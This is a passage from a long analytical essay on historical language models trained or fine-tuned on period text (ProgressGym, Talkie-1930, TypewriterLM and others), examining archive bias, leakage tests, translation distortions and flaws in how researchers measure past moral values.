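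The second remedy is better, although it conflicts somewhat with the reason for the proposal. Varnum wants simulated participants because records such as divorce and crime statistics are only indirect evidence of what people thought. If those same records have to validate the model, its answers are at first no more trustworthy than the records. The model becomes useful if it passes many such checks and researchers then ask it about something the records don't cover.

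### Poibeau's validity ladder

The computational linguist Thierry Poibeau thinks the problem is more basic than a skewed sample. His *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that these models capture the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have systematically biased, and do not simulate past minds or populations at all. A larger model would not help, because even a perfect one would still model only the archive. Yakura and colleagues, who had people talk with a model of 1930, likewise describe such a model as extending what people wrote and archives preserved, rather than representing what people in 1930 believed.

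Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims, so that researchers can judge which inferences a model supports. Textual claims are the easiest to defend. For example, Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about words whose meanings changed during industrialization, and found that it could produce both the older and the industrial senses. This supports the claim that both senses occur in its training text, which anyone can confirm by searching that text.

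A discursive claim is about how people in some setting talked about a subject. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie-1930 before its release, describes asking it about the distant future. Its answer referred to heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial," which struck Breen as authentic for a Christian of the late nineteenth century. One answer can't establish that educated Victorians usually discussed the future this way. A researcher would need answers to many versions of the question and evidence from several genres, since training data with many sermons could produce the same result on its own.

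Breen also asked 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and place of residence. The answers overwhelmingly described men, surprisingly often living in London, with professions that included physician, journalist and gentleman. This is quite plausible as a textual claim about who published in English, but absurd as a population-level claim, because censuses show that about half of the population was female and that farm workers and servants far outnumbered physicians. No census measured concern for fairness, so an equally absurd result on the MFQ could easily go unnoticed.

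Poibeau's objection has less force when the population left a large written record. We could learn something about members of Parliament in 1860 from a model trained on parliamentary debates, because the debates record many of them at length. Their private views might have differed, since they spoke in public and often for a party, but many surveys have the same problem. The objection is strongest against claims about "people in 1860," most of whom left no writing that could be used to train a model.

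### Who is missing from the archive

England around 1840 shows how the losses add up. About a third of the men and half of the women who married there signed the register with a mark instead of a name. This is a rough measure of literacy, since some people could read but not write. Most of those who could sign never published anything either.

Genre narrows the record further. Trial records are among the best sources for the speech of servants and laborers, because courts took down their words when they testified or stood trial. But Luo and colleagues had only 39 million tokens from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, for TypewriterLM, compared with 193 million from parliamentary debates, and even the debates make up less than half a percent of the training text. The Harvard books that dominate it lean toward American publications, so laborers in England are missing partly because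 of their class and partly because of their country. Books were also more likely to survive, since buyers mostly threw away cheap ballads and handbills.

Digitization loses more text, for reasons that have little to do with the past. Kocur is unusually frank about these losses for Polish. The National Library in Warsaw holds the best newspapers and magazines of the period, but its server required a login when Kocur collected the texts in the summer of 2026, so the training text contains none of its copies. The cleaning program dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, which removed 52 percent of all digits and thinned out tables and price lists. Another filter rejected bilingual gazettes from the years of Russian rule because they contained Cyrillic letters. Each decision made sense for training a model of Polish, but a historian of prices or of Russian rule would have chosen differently.

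At a Zurich workshop on historical models, a participant named Ahmad made the same point about whole societies. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports Ahmad's argument that these models could reproduce colonial hierarchies because texts survive and are digitized unequally and a few languages dominate. A model of British India trained on English books, for example, would mostly represent the people who governed it.

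### A majority with 5 percent of the text

Suppose that laborers and their families made up 80 percent of a population but wrote 5 percent of its surviving text. Suppose also that, if asked on a scale from 0 to 5 whether children should learn to respect authority, they would average 4 and everyone else would average 2. The population's average would be 3.6, but an average weighted by surviving text would be 2.1.

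| | Laborers (average 4) | Everyone else (average 2) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% | 3.6 |
| Share of the text | 5% | 95% | 2.1 |

A model that reproduced the text perfectly would average 2.1, so a society that mostly agreed with the item would appear to disagree with it. The error is

(0.80 − 0.05) × (4 − 2) = 1.5

With these shares, the error is three quarters of the difference between the two groups. If laborers and everyone else gave the same answers, there would be no error. Archive bias therefore distorts some items much more than others, and it could change the foundations' ranking as well as their scores.

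Pollsters correct for this kind of imbalance with weights. A researcher who could score the laborers' texts separately would give them a weight of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 and the rest a weight of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, which restores the average of 3.6. But the result depends heavily on a few writers who may not have been typical laborers, since few coal miners, for example, wrote autobiographies. A language model makes weighting harder because it mixes all its writers into the same parameters. The researcher can prompt it to answer as a laborer, but much of what it learned about laborers came from their employers, magistrates and clergymen.

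Varnum's first remedy would correct the estimate using the present-day class difference. If laborers today scored half a point higher than other people on this item, the correction would be 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.4, and the estimate would rise from 2.1 to about 2.5. That removes only a quarter of the error. If the class difference had since reversed, the correction would make the estimate worse. The remedy assumes that class affected attitudes in the past as it does now, but a historical psychologist would want to find out whether it did.

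If the laborers left no text, weighting is impossible. Their average could be anything from 0 to 5, so the population's average could be anything from 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. More text from the other 20 percent would not narrow that range.

### Four models trained from scratch

When Varnum gave the interview, nobody had run a historical model through a modern survey, as far as he knew. The existing models were what he called "baby steps," such as one trained on medieval European texts that gave the wrong number of planets. Researchers have since trained considerably more serious ones:

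| Model | Language | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | English | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | English | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters from 12,262 books | 1840 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish | 47, 107 and 349 million | 3.1 billion words (6.7 billion tokens) | 1918 |

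Ranke-4B, from a group of economic historians, is the closest to the original proposal. Göttlich and colleagues want to reconstruct how people reasoned before they knew what would happen, and to extend measures of attitudes backwards in time. They think prompting can never fully remove a modern model's hindsight, much as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the Second World War.

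The two smaller projects were inexpensive. Lüshi-1840 took 21 hours on a single graphics processor, and Kocur spent about $104 on computing for the three Polish models. At that price, a researcher could afford to train dozens of models, each on a different selection of texts, and see how much a score depends on the selection. However, models this small can continue a text but would probably struggle with a questionnaire.

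### How researchers test for leakage

These teams test for leakage by searching the training text for signs of later material and by measuring how the finished model responds to later events or words. The second method usually relies on surprisal, the number of bits required to encode a passage with the model. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with a probability of 1/64 takes 6, so unfamiliar material takes more bits.

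Luo and colleagues measured surprisal on one-sentence descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprisal rose around the cutoff for TypewriterLM and other historical models, but stayed fairly flat for a present-day model, Llama 3.1. They also tested the models' recall of particular events. One instruction-tuned version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated 6.2 percent of the events from before its cutoff and 0.1 percent of the later ones. The second figure is only weak evidence that no later text leaked into the training data, because a model that recalls so little would also fail to recall most of what leaked. If the training data had described 100 later events and the model recalled them at the same rate as earlier ones, the test would have caught only about six.

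The team also traced how information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 had leaked into TypewriterLM. The library had dated some journals by the year the series began, so volumes printed decades later passed the filter.

Dating is even harder in Chinese, where the digital collections often give no date of writing. In the first attempt described in *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), a program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. In the second attempt, a present-day model classified thousands of books by their titles and opening characters, and a program deleted paragraphs with telltale names or dates. Liu then searched for signs of later writing that the program had not used, and found at least four books from after 1840 and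 a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor of 1924.

Liu tested the finished model on court annals that historians compiled after 1840, which describe events year by year from before and after that date. The model's bits per character, divided by those of the modern model Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 0.96 for events up to 1820 to 1.33 for events after 1840, a factor of 1.38. For other modern models the factor was very close to 1. But the rise began around the 1820s, because most of the model's material on the Qing dynasty came from court chronicles that stop in 1820. Liu concludes that the test tracks which sources the model was trained on and cannot establish a single cutoff year. The test also missed all of the later material that the search had found.

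Kocur searched the Polish texts for modern words such as "gestapo," after checking that each word on the list was not in use earlier. This check removed "Stalin," which was a surname in the press of 1914. Spelling provided supporting evidence, since "-cja" mostly replaced the ending "-cya" after 1918. Later writing still makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the training text, including eleven volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. In tests of the finished models, the largest one's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words of the period, while two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

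Göttlich and colleagues say they trained Ranke-4B only on texts from before each cutoff, and that such models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably. They report no leakage test in their article to support this, but they promise details of their validation in a public repository.

All the published tests for leakage look for facts or words. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 could also have leaked into their model and would be difficult to detect. A journal volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act probably also discusses equality in the language of the 1960s, and a model could absorb the attitudes in that discussion without being able to name the law. Such small leakage probably has little effect on most answers, but it could matter more for an item on a subject that the older texts rarely discuss, such as a woman's rights within marriage.

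A model that passes a leakage test may still reflect a period well before its cutoff year, because the cutoff is only the latest date it should represent and most of its text may be much older. When Breen asked Talkie-1930 a hundred times what year it was, the median answer was around 1860.

### The missing comparison with early polls

Ranke-4B's latest cutoff is 1946, about eleven years after Gallup's first national polls, so researchers could compare a historical model's answers with poll responses from the period. This would be the most direct test available of whether a historical model reflects a population's views. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a model with a cutoff in the 1940s. The nearest attempt uses Talkie-1930, whose cutoff is earlier than the polls.

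The test would be fairly easy to run. In 1937, for instance, Gallup asked Americans whether they would vote for a qualified woman for president, and about a third said yes. A researcher could put the question to the model in several wordings and compare the probabilities of its answers with Gallup's figures. But newspapers printed Gallup's results, so the training text of a 1946 model might contain the answer. The researcher would need to remove reports of polls from the training text or use a model with a cutoff just before the poll.

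The early polls had biases of their own. Interviewers filled quotas instead of drawing people at random, and Gallup designed its samples to represent voters, so they included too few women, poor people and Black Southerners. Many of the same people are missing from the archive, so a model could match the polls well partly because both leave out the same groups. A fair test would compare the model with poll results reweighted to the census.

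A good match in the 1940s would still be hard to extend to 1800, because the model would have been tested on the period when archive bias was smallest. Nearly all American adults could read by 1940, and many more kinds of people were getting into print.

### Breen's useful and poor uses

Breen is enthusiastic about historical models but thinks their most obvious uses are poor ones. The models can suggest new ways to approach the sources but cannot replace reading them. Breen also dismisses using the models to simulate conversations with famous people. A model asked about Abraham Lincoln's private reasoning on emancipation will produce historical fiction, because it has no access to anything Lincoln didn't write down.

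Breen thinks these models are better used to explore the "mental furniture" of a period, the assumptions and authorities that its writers took for granted. A model trained further on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, could show which authorities someone like Kircher would cite about volcanoes. The historian can then look them up, so a wrong answer wastes only some time. Breen would also ask a model of 1911 how likely a world war was, to get a sense of what seemed possible before anyone knew the outcome.

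Talkie's makers taught it to converse by training it on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, and Breen finds its manner closer to a late Victorian parlor than to the 1920s. A model trained this way might object to "disgusting" behavior because etiquette books did. Breen also suggests training the same base model on other genres, such as the Old Bailey records. Giving both versions the MFQ would show how much their scores depend on the genre used to teach the model to answer questions.

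Breen's most ambitious suggestion comes close to what Varnum and colleagues proposed. A researcher would use legal, financial and personal records from late eighteenth-century France to simulate a thousand ordinary people, from day laborers to parish priests, and have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen calls this structured speculation about "the space of possible Frances" and doesn't expect it to reveal what happened in 1789. But a researcher could partly test the simulation against the lists of grievances that parishes all over France drew up for the king in the spring of 1789. The lists would be kept out of the training text, and the researcher would see whether the simulated villagers complained about the same things. Local lawyers and notables often helped write these documents, so the lists would not fully represent the day laborers' views.

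## ProgressGym: a questionnaire for models of nine centuries

For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a model for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and asked all nine the same moral questions, including items from the MFQ. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to a moral survey of most of a millennium, although the team had a different aim.

ProgressGym responds to a worry about value lock-in. Chatbots learn present-day moral views and repeat them to a great many people, which could entrench whatever is wrong with those views. The goal is to find training methods that let an AI system's values keep up with moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery. Testing such a method requires people whose values change, and the historical models stand in for them. In one test, an AI system adjusts to each century's model in turn and earns points for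 answering moral questions as that model does.

In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, a funding request, Qiu described the project as still at an early stage. The simulation could be useful even if its thirteenth-century model is not very medieval, but the models' values do need to differ from century to century.

### Turning Llama 3 into a model of the thirteenth century

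Every model began as the 8- or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a present-day model from Meta. The team then trained each one further on text from a single century, drawn from a 38-gigabyte collection dated 1221 to 2022. In the terms used earlier, they are fine-tuned on period text and keep what Llama learned from modern text.

The period text was a tiny addition to Llama 3's training data. Meta had trained the model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Qiu's team used at most 3 gigabytes per century, which is roughly 0.7 billion tokens of English, or one for every 20,000 in the original training. The thirteenth-century text was far smaller. According to *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-70B-C013-pretrain*, the page that documents the larger model for that century, each pass through the text took about 33 steps of 128 passages. Even if every passage filled Llama 3's limit of 8,192 tokens, the text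 would total only about 35 million tokens.

Most of the learning also happened early. In the team's usual settings, the size of each adjustment to the model is proportional to the eleventh power of the share of training that remains. After the first of four passes, three quarters of the training remains, so the adjustments are down to about 4 percent of their starting size (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04). *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-8B-C021-instruct*, the page for a revised model of the twenty-first century, shows the same pattern. The model's error on held-out text fell from 1.261 to 1.223 between steps 200 and 400, within the first pass, and the other three passes lowered it only to about 1.219. Qiu and colleagues chose their settings after searching for the ones that best instilled historical values, so training harder was probably not an easy improvement.

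The kind of text varies by century. Legal documents make up about 69 percent of the collection's characters, and Early English Books Online, a library of early printed books that includes many sermons, makes up another 18 percent. The early books dominate the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and legal documents dominate the most recent ones. A difference between the models of 1600 and 2000 may therefore partly reflect the difference between sermons and legal documents. Qiu and colleagues list this among their limitations and suggest reweighting the sources.

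Next, the models learned to answer questions from about 3,000 examples. GPT-4 selected these from three public collections, keeping only exchanges it rated "timeless" and "value-neutral." This keeps out obvious modern opinions, but living people and present-day models still wrote the answers, so their style is modern. When the team asked the larger thirteenth-century model about the relation between God and the King, it answered that God is the ultimate ruler and that the King must uphold God's laws. It added that "in many monarchies" the King is often considered appointed by God, which is how an encyclopedia would put it. A cleric of 1250 would more likely have stated as fact what God had ordained. The twenty-first-century model answered that the relationship depends on the cultural and religious context. The period text seems to have changed the content of the answer but not its detached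 tone.

The team evidently saw this problem, and stopped the revised models' question-answering stage after 10 steps, or about 640 examples, to limit the "erosion" of values learned from period text. TypewriterLM's makers instead built its answers from the words of old sources, which seems to lower quality only slightly. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, one version of TypewriterLM won 46.5 percent of the time against GPT-1900, which had learned from freely written modern answers.

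### Medieval text in modern English

Before any of this training, the team used a small present-day model, Mistral-7B, to clean the texts. They told it to correct scanning errors, remove modern editors' notes, and translate "ancient English or non-English languages into modern English," staying as faithful as possible. It could skip passages that needed no work.

There are practical reasons to translate. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tried fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on historical Dutch, but the model kept reverting to modern Dutch even when told not to. The paper translated its sources too, but it studied copyright and didn't need a period voice.

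The cleaning appears to have changed the meaning of at least one sample in ProgressGym's dataset. The sample, dated 1491, begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die." Its source is almost certainly the treatise on dying well that William Caxton printed around then, which opens "Whan ony of lyklyhode shal deye," meaning when someone is likely to die. Mistral-7B apparently mistranslated "of lyklyhode" as "of the lucky ones."

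Cleaning the text could damage even English that needed no translating. A sample from 1831 quotes a speech in *The Merchant of Venice* about dangerous rocks which, "touching but my gentle vessel's side," would scatter a ship's spices on the water. In the cleaned text, the line has become "Which vessel touches me gently." Some of what the nineteenth-century model learned as nineteenth-century English was therefore written by Mistral-7B.

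Neither mistake matters morally, but moral words are just as easy to mistranslate. In Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, a "lewed man" is an uneducated layman. If a translator writes "lewd man," a remark about schooling becomes one about sexual vice, and a model of the fourteenth century learns a concern with purity that wasn't there. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) treats replacing a word's ancient sense with its modern one as a separate type of error.

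A correct translation can also lose information. When Othello says "I do not think but Desdemona's honest," he means that she is faithful to him. A good modern version would say "faithful," but Shakespeare's audience used "honest" for both a woman's chastity and a man's truthfulness. The translation separates these into two modern concepts. Under the MFQ, chastity would fall under purity and truthfulness under no foundation. A researcher could not tell from the translated text whether people in 1600 kept the two apart.

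Translation may also make different centuries sound alike. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) cites work by Levchenko in which present-day models transcribing eighteenth-century Russian books sometimes modernized the text and sometimes made it too archaic, as if all old writing came from one period. *LLMs for Translation* (2025), on Ottoman Turkish sources, warns that safety filters may flag or block violent passages. A corpus that lost its accounts of floggings and massacres would seem gentler than the period was, though nobody has reported that Mistral-7B removed any.

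Qiu and colleagues asked for text that was "clean and perfectly readable," but other methods change the original less. The spelling task in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) turns "fallynge" into "falling" but keeps "hath" and forbids replacing obsolete words with modern ones. *Adapting Multilingual Embedding Models to Historical Luxembourgish* (2025) uses a prompt that specifies a translation that keeps the original expressions and tone, even if the result sounds bad. For English after about 1500, correcting the spelling would probably have been enough, and it would have preserved the older words. Latin and Middle English are harder, since Llama 3 may not learn much from them untranslated.

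### From 1,868 questions to nineteen numbers

The questionnaire combines the difficult scenarios from MoralChoice, the MFQ, and a survey that sorts people's worldviews into traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated. Together they supplied 1,868 questions. Reworded versions and questions written by a language model brought the total to 5,104. The MFQ has thirty scored items, so it contributed very few of the questions directly.

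One of them is the "team player" item. Given the statement, the model chooses between "I agree with this statement" and "I do not agree with this statement." These two options replace the six-point scale, so the answer no longer distinguishes mild from strong agreement. A probability of 0.9 for "I agree" may reflect only weak agreement, just as a person can be quite sure that they agree slightly.

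GPT-4 was supposed to remove questions that depend on a particular time. Its prompt defines a timeless question as one that people could have discussed at any point in the past millennium, with no reference, even implicit, to a period or technology. But the "team player" item is one of the three examples the team chose to print. Another is about a university student who misses a graded assignment, although scholars at the university in Paris in 1250 had no graded assignments. The third is about a scientific discovery about the origin of the universe.

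So the filter was lenient, perhaps because GPT-4 has trouble detecting that a familiar phrase is recent. *HALTT* (2026), a project on the history of hateful words, reports a similar problem. Present-day models tend to classify words that are offensive now as having always been offensive, so the project's researchers checked the models' work by hand at each step. ProgressGym's questions could also have been checked by hand, since a historian could have read all 1,868 of the original ones in a few days.

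As in MoralChoice, the researchers put each question to the model in several templates and averaged the results:

M(a | x) = Σ p(a | t(x)) × p(t), summed over all templates t

Here x is the question, a is an answer, t(x) is the question as worded in template t, and p(t) is the template's weight. If a model's probability of agreeing with the "team player" item is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three equally weighted templates, its average is 0.6.

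Each question is labeled with the dimensions it concerns. The nineteen dimensions include the five foundations, the four worldviews, and rules such as not deceiving people. A model's score on a dimension is the sum of its averages over all the questions with that label, and the nineteen scores form its value vector. Because the scores are sums, a dimension with more questions gets a larger number. If loyalty had 200 questions and purity 50, a model that averaged 0.5 on both would score 100 on loyalty and 25 on purity.

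For the sum to make sense, the researchers have to decide which answer counts. Qiu and colleagues define it as the "progressively-inclined" one, but this probably means only that the answer counts toward its dimension. The first choice in the "team player" item puts the group before self-expression, which few people would call progressive, and the prompt for writing new questions makes Choice 1 the one that takes the foundation seriously. Taken literally, the definition would make any rise in the scores moral progress, although the researchers describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of progress. A reader who took it literally could also get the direction of a trend in loyalty backwards.

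If Choice 1 were always the counted answer, a model that tends to pick the first option would also score too high on all five foundations, unless some templates reversed the order.

### Opposite preferences with a similarity of 0.72

To compare two centuries, Qiu and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of their value vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

Suppose there are only two dimensions, loyalty and fairness, with one question each. One model scores (0.7, 0.3) and another scores (0.3, 0.7), so each prefers what the other rejects. The dot product of the two vectors is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Both vectors have a length of √0.58, so their cosine is 0.42 / 0.58, or about 0.72.

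That looks like fairly good agreement. The cosine can be negative only if some entries are negative, and probabilities never are. Subtracting 0.5 from each score first, so that zero means no preference, gives a very different result:

| First model | Second model | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.72 | −1.00 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.15) | 1.00 | 0.37 |
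| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.93 | undefined |

In the second row, one model is half as likely as the other to endorse anything, yet their cosine similarity is 1, the same as for identical models. Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between scores, so it would not detect a general decline in moral concern. In the third row, the model that answers at random is closer to the first model by this measure than the model with real but opposite preferences.

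Disagreement can lower the cosine even less with real value vectors. If all of two models' average probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.8, their cosine cannot fall below 0.80. The same problem affects the project's own benchmark, where the best method in the test described earlier scored 7.03 out of a possible 8, an average cosine of 0.88 per century. It is hard to say whether that is good without knowing what a method that ignored the centuries would have scored.

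The charts for the revised models use a rescaled cosine, which suggests that the team noticed how close together the values were. Rescaling can make small differences visible, but it cannot restore the overall level of the scores, which the cosine discards. The team also charted each century's scores on all nineteen dimensions, which is more informative.

### Flat moral scores and changing worldviews

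The original models were generally less similar on the worldview questions the further apart their centuries were. On the moral foundations, similarity was high for every pair, including the thirteenth-century and twenty-first-century models.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been relatively stable throughout history. But they also cite these evaluations as a sign of the models' "limited ability" to reflect historical value trends, and they trained the revised set hoping to do better. The same flat chart can't be good evidence for both, because if the models fail to pick up changes in values, their agreement doesn't show that values were stable.

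Real stability is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The MFQ has an authority item on the roles of men and women, and American opinion on that subject changed greatly within about forty years. Some moral concerns may well be ancient, but it would be surprising if answers to all these questions had barely changed in eight centuries.

The training texts differ from century to century. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate sample passages on five themes, trained a program to predict the ratings from the passages' vectors, and applied it to the whole collection. The ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and dropped sharply after the seventeenth, which they connect with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. The many early printed books may also have contributed to the peak. Whatever the cause, the models could have learned a change this large from the texts, and their worldview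 answers suggest that they learned some of it.

Worldview questions were also better able to show a change. One question on how to interpret a discovery about the universe lists God's purposeful creation as the first of four answers, and a model just trained on many sermons would tend to choose it. The format helps too, because the model has to name its favorite and least favorite answers, so a gain for one worldview is usually a loss for another. On the foundation questions, a model can endorse everything, which keeps the cosine high.

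### Pretraining, translation or the questions themselves

Llama 3's modern training is probably the main reason the moral answers stayed alike. All nine models share it, and the period text was small by comparison. If so, the models for the centuries with the least text should be closest to ordinary Llama. Underwood and colleagues cite other work in which knowledge from the original training leaked into models fine-tuned for historical linguistics. In *Chronologic*, models trained only on historical text did best when scored by the probability they gave to period answers, which is also how ProgressGym measures a model's values.

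Translation should distort texts from the earliest centuries most and those from after 1800 much less, since most English from then on needs no translating. But the models of the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries did not differ clearly on the moral foundations, as they should have if translation were the main cause, so it can't explain the whole result. Translation is also unlikely to have removed a writer's main opinions, since a sermon against disobedience is still against disobedience in modern English. It probably affected finer distinctions, such as the one between the two senses of "honest."

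The questions themselves may be a more serious problem, because removing everything tied to a period also removes much of what people of different periods disagreed about. Questions on slavery, witchcraft, dueling or the divine right of kings would separate the centuries easily, but a strict filter would reject them all. The filter was lenient enough to let the "team player" item through, but an item like that doesn't help either, because its wording is modern and it isn't about anything that people in 1300 argued over. The questionnaire is therefore biased toward stable answers, regardless of which models take it.

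The cosine would make the remaining differences look even smaller. This part of the problem takes the least work to check, because it only requires recalculating scores from answers the models have already given.

An experiment could separate the other causes. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of Llama on seventeenth-century text translated by Mistral-7B, and another on the same text with only the spelling corrected. Both models would then answer the filtered questions and a set that a historian had written about disputes of the time. If only the historian's questions moved the answers away from the original Llama's, the filtered questionnaire was the obstacle. If neither set moved them much, the obstacle was Llama's modern training. Giving the same questions to a model trained from scratch on seventeenth-century text would then show how much the Llama base had limited the change in answers.

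The revised charts include a comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chatbot version of the smaller model. The comparison is sensible but isn't quite the right control, because Meta's chatbot went through far more instruction tuning than the historical models did. A better control would be the base model tuned on the same 3,000 examples, with no period text. Another would be a Llama fine-tuned on a random mixture of all nine centuries, which would show the effect of training on old books in general.

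### What other researchers could keep

ProgressGym improves on most questionnaire studies by averaging over several templates and reading probabilities instead of single answers. Screening for dated items is also the right idea, although a person should check the results.

ProgressGym's most valuable feature is that its nine models of each size share an architecture, a starting point and a set of instruction examples. Any difference between the models of 1600 and 1800 must therefore come from their training text, including Mistral-7B's changes to it, or from chance. To rule out chance, the team would need to train each century's model more than once on different random samples of text and measure how much the scores vary.

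Few people seem to have taken this up. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and the team invited others to contribute new tests and methods in the slides for its talk, PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym*. As of May 2025, the last code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, was in March of that year. Qiu's funding request, which included about $10,000 for computing and other development costs, raised nothing. The project's collection page, *ProgressGym*, describes the moral questions as a "demonstrative" dataset and lists parts of the public leaderboard as still under construction. Hobbyists have merged some of the larger models into general-purpose chatbots, a use unrelated to history.

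*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a later paper, examines feedback between people and chatbots with a mathematical model, simulations and real conversations from the WildChat collection. It finds that the diversity of concepts in those conversations fell when new versions of the language models came out, which partly supports the original worry about lock-in. This evidence doesn't depend on whether a fine-tuned Llama model accurately represents thirteenth-century views.

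No published study appears to have used the nine models to make a claim about what people of a given century valued. But the texts, models and questions are all public, so a historian could rerun the MFQ items alone and report each century's answers, rather than a cosine similarity, alongside ordinary Llama's.

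## Talkie-1930: opinion-poll questions rewritten for a model of 1930

ProgressGym used GPT-4 to screen its questions, and GPT-4 accepted the "team player" item as timeless. Yakura and colleagues did this work mostly by hand, for twelve questions that they put to Talkie-1930, a historical model trained from scratch. They needed the answers for an experiment on living people rather than a survey of the past, but they still had to rewrite old opinion-poll questions so that a model of 1930 could answer them. Their account of what went wrong is useful to anyone who wants to adapt the MFQ.

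### A model of pre-1931 English and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English, nearly five times as much text as TypewriterLM had. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The newspapers are an advantage for studying opinion, since TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from library books. The text stops at the end of 1930 because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

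The team also trained a twin model on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. According to the release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computation. Comparing the two therefore avoids the usual differences in size and design.

The two models' texts still differ in more than their dates. People write different things on web pages than in patents and court decisions. The old texts also had to be transcribed by machine, which introduced many errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. More accurate modern transcription programs were unsuitable because they sometimes inserted modern facts. Transcription errors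 are probably one reason Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests.

The date in Talkie's name is only approximate. The model can give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. But most of its training text is much older than 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Benjamin Breen quotes an answer in which Mr. Buchanan is the current president and people expect Mr. Lincoln to succeed him, which would make the year 1860 or early 1861.

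### From about 464 questions to twelve

Yakura and colleagues started with two pools of survey questions. The first had about 420 wordings, some from a collection of repeated questions about morality assembled by the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert. The rest were Gallup questions from 1935 to 1969, with their original wording, year and marginal (the share of respondents who gave each answer). Most questions in the psychologists' collection ask whether some behavior has become more common over the past ten years. A model can't answer those, so most of the usable questions are from Gallup.

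The paper mislabels the source of the old questions as the "Gallup World Poll," an international survey that began in 2005. Questions from 1936 or 1962 come from Gallup's polls of Americans, where readers can check the marginals.

The second pool had 44 questions from the General Social Survey. The survey is too large to read through, so the researchers ranked its questions by how much the share of people agreeing had changed between the first and latest waves, then took the top question in each subject category. This method suits an experiment that needs visible contrasts between periods, but in a survey of the past it would exaggerate the difference between 1930 and today. ProgressGym's filter for timeless questions probably understated such differences.

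The researchers then applied six criteria to the original wording of each question. The last was that the question could pass ethical review. Here are the other five, each with a question that failed it:

| A question had to | Example of a failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Be answerable from text before 1930 | Approval of a Supreme Court decision of 1954 | Rewritten to be about teaching children of different races in the same schools |
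| Call for an evaluation | Whether smoking is a cause of lung cancer | Rejected as a question of fact |
| Contain no moral vocabulary | Whether sex before marriage is wrong (1969) | Rewritten without "wrong" |
| Make sense in both eras | Opinion of "the birth control movement" (1936) | Rewritten to be about the practice |
| Draw a verdict from the model | The amount a government spends on relief | Completed with a size, such as "large" |

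The smoking question shows why the second criterion matters. Americans' answers to it changed a great deal in the twentieth century because of what they learned about cancer, not because their morals changed. The researchers also excluded questions about behavior, such as whether someone had been to church in the past week, and questions that asked for predictions, such as whether a government lottery would encourage gambling.

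Two of the researchers independently rated each remaining question for its moral content and its fit with the period, which left 41 questions. The study used twelve of these, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. Their subjects include capital punishment, spanking, contraception, euthanasia, interracial marriage and police permits for guns. Talkie and GPT-5.5, a present-day OpenAI model, gave opposing answers to ten of the twelve. Yakura and colleagues call the set a sample of contested positions and warn against generalizing from it, so the result doesn't show how often people in 1930 would have disagreed with us on moral questions.

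Most of the MFQ would fail this screening. The fifteen scored items in its first part depend on the words "right or wrong" and require respondents to report on their own thinking. Many items in the second part include a word such as "should" or "disgusting." Rewriting could save a few. The inheritance item might become "For rich children to inherit a fortune and poor children nothing is," with the verdict left open. But nobody has tested this version on living people, and a one-word verdict can't be included in a six-number average without a new scoring rule.

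### What the rewriting changed

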